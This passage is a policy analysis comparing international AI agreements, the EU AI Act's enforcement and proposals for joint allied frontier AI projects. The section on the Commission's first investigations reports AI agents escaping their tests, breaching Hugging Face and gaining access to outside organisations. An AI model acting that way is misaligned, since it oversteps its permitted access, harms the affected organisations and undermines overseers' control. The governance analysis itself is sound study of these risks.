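Britain learned about the encryption weaknesses because the US government chose to share them. Common rules could give states a firmer claim to such warnings, and a say in how developers test and release their models. Groups of governments have agreed on principles, codes and laws for AI since 2019. Four questions help to compare these agreements: who is bound, what they agreed to do, who checks that they do it, and what a developer or government did differently because of the agreement. The last question is the hardest to answer, because companies often promise what they already planned to do.

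These agreements contain different kinds of rule. A technical standard describes how to do or measure something, such as testing whether a model can write working attack code. Breaking a legal duty carries a penalty, while breaking a voluntary promise mainly causes embarrassment. A law can turn a standard into a legal duty by requiring companies to follow it, so governments care who writes the standards.

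| Agreement | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | Nobody in law; nearly 50 governments support them | Broad aims such as fairness, safety and accountability | The OECD tracks national policies | Several laws share a definition of AI |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Nobody in law; companies can volunteer | 11 actions on testing, security and openness | The OECD publishes companies' answers but doesn't audit them | Some developers publish comparable reports |
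| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of member states | Little so far |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nobody | Developing tests together | The institutes compare results | Better testing methods |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Duties that rise with risk | The European Commission and national regulators | Developers signed a code and handed over documents |
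| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | Nobody | Favouring growth and innovation | Nobody | Nothing visible yet |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nobody in law; nine governments and nine companies signed | Shared evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | No named body | Too early to tell |

### Voluntary promises

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 with the first Trump administration's support. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Governments could agree so widely because the principles are very general. Few would object to AI that is "robust, secure and safe", but it is hard to show that a particular developer has broken that principle.

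The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. The EU copied the updated wording from November 2023 almost exactly into the AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it too. A company can therefore apply roughly the same test in many countries to check whether a law covers its product, although the test doesn't establish what the law requires.

The G7 tried to be more specific by agreeing a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima process, named after the 2023 summit in Japan. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. The shared questions make it easier to compare companies, but probably had less effect on how companies behave, since the leading developers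 already published much of this information and nobody checks their answers.

A promise made at the 2024 Seoul summit had more effect. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining which dangers would make them hold back a model. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline influenced them.

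Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had kept to them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google disagreed, and no institution had the authority to settle the dispute.

The newest promises go further on paper. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to put testing tools in a public collection. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control,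 including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks.

The declaration's wording gives developers wide discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will only explore whether they need a formal mechanism for cooperating on incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Outsiders can still use the declaration to ask the companies that signed whether they could have shut down the agents that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026.

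### Joint tests and a new name

Governments have made steadier progress on measurement. The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. If two governments get different results from the same test, a company could pass in one country and fail in the other, so governments that share a rule also need to agree on how to run the tests.

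A later exercise covered ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes found that models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. This finding is useful to countries whose citizens will mostly use AI in their own language, and a small institute would have struggled to produce it alone.

The network didn't need any company's permission to test an open-weight model, but the institutes depend on developers to test closed ones. Good relations with a developer can bring results. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let someone take over computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is among the clearest examples of a government body changing a frontier product, but it came from a direct arrangement between OpenAI and its own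 government, not from the network. Britain's institute has similar arrangements with American companies, but they reportedly did not get it early access to Mythos 5.1.

The network has also changed its stated purpose. In February 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and that June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October, according to the White House, the Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea refocused the center's partnerships with those countries' institutes on "metrology [the science of measurement] and standards innovation". In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

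The order of events suggests that American preferences shaped the new name. The other members may have considered it a minor concession to keep the country with the most frontier developers in the network. The name also didn't rule out any of the network's earlier work, since the joint tests mostly measured models. But measurements don't protect anyone until someone decides which results are too dangerous, and the new name leaves out that decision.

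The bilateral clauses could let the United States influence foreign AI rules without joining any agreement on what AI companies must do. If American, Japanese and South Korean institutes agree on a test, companies in those countries will find it easiest to use it everywhere, and other governments may write it into law because it already exists. There is no public sign yet that the deals have produced such a test.

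### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, Israel, the EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In its first year it received more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications.

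The treaty has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on unreleased systems. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". That compromise helped keep the United States in the negotiations, but it means a state can join without creating any new duty for its AI developers.

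Members of the convention must report on what they have done, and a conference of the parties will discuss the reports, but there is no court or fine to enforce the rules. The convention is unlikely to affect how OpenAI trains a model, but it could help a citizen whose government uses AI to decide on benefits or asylum, because states have to provide a way to challenge such decisions.

### The EU's market and penalties

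The EU is also a coalition, of 27 states, but it can pass binding laws and control access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The company must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

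The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations does. A company in Texas that wants to sell such a model in Paris must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Belfield's proposed threshold for chip-exporting states is ten times higher, so the EU's rule covers more models.

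These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and evaluate models itself. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

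A fine on this scale would do little to deter the largest developers. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million, less than 2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Barring developers from the European market would hurt them far more, but it would also hurt European customers, so the Commission has reason to use that power sparingly.

### What companies and governments did because of the Act

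Developers can show that they follow the Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. About two dozen signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still follow the Act, and may have to show in some other way that it complies.

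The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect". It works best when a company cannot easily make a separate European version of its product. A social network can change its privacy settings just for users in France, but an AI developer would have to pay for training twice to offer one model with good security in Europe and another with weak security elsewhere. A model sold in both Paris and São Paulo is therefore likely to have much the same risk assessment in both places.

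Safety practices that a developer adopted worldwide only because of the Act are hard to find. The largest companies had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and in September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's clearest addition is an outside body that can demand documents and punish a company for breaking its commitments.

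Companies can also respond by withholding products from Europe. Since 2024, Meta's licences for several Llama models that handle images have excluded users based in the EU. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute at the time was over data protection, not the AI Act. A coalition with a smaller market would face such exclusions more often.

Other governments have borrowed parts of the Act. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also has specific rules for AI used in sensitive areas and models trained with very large amounts of compute. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government delayed fines by at least a year. Japan passed a law in 2025 with no penalties. Both governments want to attract AI investment, and neither has a market as large as the EU's.

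The EU has also softened its own rules. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That November it proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The US government had criticised European regulation, but so had European companies. More than 40 executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

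The rules for frontier models held up better. In April 2025, the Trump administration pressed the EU to drop the code of practice, but the Commission published it about two months late and kept to its dates for general-purpose models. The pressure didn't remove the duties that affect American developers most.

### The first investigations

The Commission soon had to apply its new powers to a difficult case. OpenAI agents had breached Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model under test had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.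 The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

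The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from "the development" of those models, as well as their sale and use. The Commission could argue that a developer already selling such models in Europe should have considered the danger that an agent would escape from a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

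Under the companies' reading, the EU's power begins only when a model goes on sale, but agents can do damage before then. The Paris Declaration explicitly covers training and internal use, so on this point a voluntary promise would cover more than the strongest AI law. Under the Commission's reading, a coalition of 27 states could influence how American laboratories run experiments in the United States. In response to the requests, two leading developers have already handed over more information than they offered voluntarily. It is too early to say whether the requests will lead anyone to test agents more safely.

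### Democracies with competing norms

Coalitions have had the most success with technical standards, because governments can agree on how to test a model while disagreeing about what to do with the result. Coalitions have also won promises from developers when a deadline and a public event made it awkward to refuse. Among these agreements, only the EU's has so far imposed enforceable duties on frontier developers. The United States is now organising other countries against such duties.

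Thirty-five countries endorsed the Declaration on AI Opportunity, launched at the Pax Silica summit on 25 June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." On that day, the United States still banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. A State Department representative told the newspaper that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive".

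The American position is more consistent than it looks, because Washington mainly objects to other governments restricting American companies. In February 2026, Helberg promised that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

The Pax Silica AI declaration contains only intentions, with no promise to repeal any law or avoid new ones. In the full text, given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", hope to expand access to compute and will look for chances to export AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes them as committing to growth over strict regulation, which is a stronger commitment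 than the text contains. The declaration's most likely use is in diplomacy, where American officials could quote it to a partner that was drafting strict rules.

The global AI summits have also moved towards declarations that have more signatories but ask less of developers. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 28 signatories that focused on safety. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary text at New Delhi in February 2026. MeriTalk notes that this text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the Trump administration's views.

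Then, in September 2026, Norway and Finland led a call in the other direction. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also want UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. However, the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring such testing.

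Eight of the 20 countries (Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) also appear in The National's list of Pax Silica members, as does the EU. Pax Silica members did not necessarily endorse the Declaration on AI Opportunity, but the overlap shows that many governments don't want to choose a side. They don't have to yet, because a country can favour investment and support testing at the same time, and neither text requires its signatories to give anything up. A government would have to choose if it proposed a testing law and Washington threatened to withhold chips or models in response.

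Canada signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. ORF America notes that critics fault Pax Silica for leaving out Canada and Mexico. Canada may have found it easier to support stricter rules because it had no membership in the group to lose.

European governments take the American texts seriously. Before the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, EU countries raised concerns about its vague definitions, its language on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). None of the ten countries that signed on the first day was an EU member. A non-binding text would not stop the Commission from enforcing the AI Act, but it could give Washington grounds to complain about enforcement.

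The two sides also lack a regular forum for settling such disputes, because their Trade and Technology Council has lapsed. Blablová and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Commission was discussing a new dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets. If those talks continue, the Commission may be negotiating with the US government about digital rules while deciding whether to fine two of America's leading AI companies.

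## Whether another frontier developer would make AI safer

The European Commission learned of the summer's breaches only after they had happened. Some people who worry about dangerous AI want allied governments to build frontier models themselves, more carefully than companies do. Others who share this worry think a new developer would intensify the competition that makes companies careless. Belfield and Brundage propose merging existing developers instead of adding one.

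AI companies' own staff complain about this competition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a growing view among developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that doing so alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage.

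### How a joint project could help

A government that controls a frontier model alone can withhold it from other countries, or use it against them, with few internal objections. Abecassis and colleagues expect this to be harder for a project with several owners, because the owners' interests differ. Spain, for example, might object to a ban on sales to Latin America. But differing interests would be dangerous if a model could help people make weapons and one member still wanted to sell it. The founders would need a rule that lets a minority of members block a release but not force one.

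Abecassis and colleagues also point out that a public project would have no duty to pursue short-term profit or market share. It could spend six more months testing a model without shareholders demanding a release. But ministers who had spent hundreds of billions on it might be just as impatient. Abecassis and colleagues themselves urge governments to act fast because a "critical window of opportunity is closing", and a project created to stop its members falling behind would also have reason to hurry.

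The project could also work on safer designs. According to Brundage, outside scientists who study how models work internally mostly have to use open models somewhat behind the best ones, while companies study their strongest models in private. A public laboratory could let outsiders examine a stronger model under supervision, and publish safety methods for other developers to use. However, a laboratory that only did safety research could provide much of this benefit for far less money.

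Another developer would add experts who can check the others. Amazon's researchers, for instance, found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards in June. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competitors have the knowledge and the motive to expose each other's malpractice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) Competitors may also publish safety research to look more responsible.

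### How it could add to the race

A race leaves less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and may reward whoever drops safety precautions. The essay cites a 2016 model in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger. In their model, each team chooses its level of caution once and cannot respond to what the others do.

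In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed share, g, of the firms' top speed. When the better of the two firms' AI models gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose the firms are level, and their profits grow at a yearly rate d if both race. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction g of top speed, profits grow at gd, so caution lowers their growth rate by (1 − g)d. They do better by keeping pace with safety if the yearly risk from racing, suitably averaged, is higher than that reduction. If profits grow 10% a year when both race and safety advances at half of top speed, the risk would have to exceed 5% a year.

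Even then, each firm has to expect the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the risk is low and that racing cannot last when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, while hidden progress makes it less likely, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else, which is a point in favour of public ownership.

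In the cautious pattern, a firm that is behind still races, because catching up raises its profits and the risk depends only on the leading AI model. A coalition would start behind, so in this analysis it would add no danger until it caught up. In reality, a follower's AI model could be stolen or carelessly released before then. The analysis also covers only two firms, so it cannot show how a third would change their behaviour.

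A developer can pause for about as long as its lead over its nearest rival. If that rival is six months behind, a coalition three months behind would halve the possible pause, while one nine months behind wouldn't change it. The objection to a joint project therefore grows stronger the better the project does at catching up. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support a European frontier model because it "might create another party to the AI race". Their worry is misplaced if the new developer stays behind the existing rival, but it applies to Leicht's own $500 billion design, which aims for the frontier.

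The same reasoning applies to defence. Early access to a model like Mythos gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can use an equally good open model. A coalition would shorten that head start only if it caught up sooner than open models do and then released its own model openly or a copy leaked. The coalition's own defenders would benefit because they wouldn't have to wait for an American company to give them access, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did for three months.

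Theft would be the more serious problem if members ran their own copies of the model, one of several options that Abecassis and colleagues leave to the founders. If each of ten sites had a 2% chance of losing the model to thieves each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18% (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). Thieves would also look for the weakest site. Belfield writes that protection against a hostile state might involve intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and windowless rooms without personal phones. Every member would have to impose such conditions on researchers whom other laboratories were trying to hire.

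### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield wants the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western AI companies to train frontier models together. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one model there as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two.

The partnership would then absorb its Western competitors through the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to it first, and eventually perhaps only to it. After using the chips for training, it could pass them on to approved companies and agencies in member countries. Other developers could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, but they would struggle to train frontier models. Belfield expects the number of leading projects to fall "from perhaps four projects to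 perhaps one".

The United States would have most of the power over the remaining developer. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States gets first access to the most advanced capabilities. Allies could object to decisions or leave, but would probably have no formal vote. Leaving would be a weak threat, because the data centres and their security staff would be American.

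Belfield accepts that this concentrates power but thinks rising costs are already concentrating it. A joint project would also be harder to misuse in secret, since its members would have to know when a training run was starting and how much compute it needed. They could share some of this information with China to reassure it, although Belfield would exclude China from the project because of espionage.

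In Belfield's rankings, which are judgments rather than measurements, the partnership comes above both private companies and a purely American government project on legitimacy, safety, reducing rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. The American project comes first on security. Private companies come first on feasibility, and the partnership comes last.

### Brundage's CERN for AI

Brundage's project would also merge companies' and countries' efforts, but in a different order. Members would first develop secure chips and data centres. Then they would do safety research together, test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would complete these steps before pooling computing power and methods to build much stronger AI. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the models.

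Companies could join gradually. One might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. They could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. The United States would ideally lead from the start, but Brundage hopes every country will eventually take part. He thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long.

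Brundage wants to concentrate the technology but share control over its use. Governments and the public would help set the rules for AI behaviour, and the riskiest decisions would need wider approval. The project might choose some decision-makers by lot, partly because a company with a secret rival model could otherwise vote to delay the joint one. Brundage admits that a badly designed project could concentrate power more than the present system does, and he leaves most of the voting rules open.

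A merged project might also speed AI up. Brundage expects faster progress once members combine their compute, and would rely on their lead to give them time to work on safety. Forethought points out in a 2024 note that China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

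### Giving allies a veto

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a merger with firmer limits on the United States. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding countries. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founding countries, and any four could block a major decision.

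Allies would have some physical control too. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six would have to cooperate to unlock it. This would make theft from a single government less useful, though any data centre running the model would still need a working copy.

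These controls would give allies more say than Belfield's plan, but Washington would have to accept them first. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. In one version, they would threaten to cut corners and race faster if Washington refused. The threat might get the Americans to negotiate, but carrying it out would endanger everyone.

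Members would also agree not to train frontier models outside the project. A related proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. That could leave room for competition if developers can technically separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

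None of these mergers would end the race with China unless China joined. A proposal published in Lawfare calls for a joint US–China laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that neither country could gain a lasting lead by racing. Belfield considers such a laboratory neither feasible nor desirable. It would also have to stay ahead of anything either government built in secret.

### Inspectors before a laboratory

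Some safety advocates want governments to agree on limits for AI developers first, then create an international agency to check compliance, and leave any joint laboratory for later. They think the main obstacle is enforcement rather than a shortage of research. A new laboratory might discover a safer way to train AI, but it couldn't make OpenAI or DeepSeek use that method. Governments can also set up an agency without persuading rival companies to merge.

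Others reply that states without frontier AI will have little say over what the inspectors may see. Abecassis and colleagues think a joint model would make its members "rule-makers" in AI governance. Leicht doesn't believe any US government would let foreign countries dictate how American companies develop AI, and expects those companies to ask Washington for help whenever foreign rules burden them. Leicht thinks middle powers might influence development only after becoming much stronger.

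The record so far supports a narrower version of this reply. The EU has no developer to match OpenAI or Anthropic, yet both companies have given it documents about their breaches. Britain has one of the best testing institutes but a much smaller market, and it reportedly didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Market size seems to have helped more than owning a leading model would have, though two cases are weak evidence.

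Owning a developer can also make a government less keen on inspection. Mistral's chief executive was among the business leaders who asked the EU to pause its AI Act in 2025. Governments that had invested $500 billion in a laboratory would have much more reason to protect it from delays.

### Three possible outcomes

The table compares the present situation with a successful coalition developer and a merger of Western developers.

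| | Two national leaders | A third, coalition developer | One merged allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | The United States and China, with several companies each | The same, plus the coalition | The allied project and China's developers |
| Who can refuse access | Washington, Beijing and each company | The same for their own models; coalition members for theirs | Mainly Washington in Belfield's plan; Washington or any four other founders in Forethought's |
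| Who can slow down | Either government on its own side; both together for the whole frontier | Each on its own side; all three together for the whole frontier | The project, for about as long as its lead over China |

A third developer does the most to protect access, because its members would still have a model if Washington cut them off. A merger does the most to make slowing down possible. The leading American companies are closely matched, so one that pauses may soon fall behind. A merged project could slow down for as long as the West stayed ahead of China, though that lead may be only a few months. But an ally that fell out with the merged project could turn only to Chinese models or older open ones.

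The leading companies could provide the first useful evidence on whether a merger is needed. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several have supported a slower pace since September. If two of these companies delayed a model, let outsiders check that they had stopped, and kept to the agreement, there would be less need to merge them. If one used the other's pause to get ahead, the case for a merger would be stronger.

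A small joint project could test whether public owners are more careful. Its members could publish the share of compute they spend on safety and record whether they hold back a model that fails a test even when a competitor releases a similar one. They could also hire attackers to try to steal a harmless model from every site. For a merger, the most important test would be whether the US government obeyed an allied vote to delay a model it wanted to release. The partners could try this with a less powerful system before the allies gave up their own developers.
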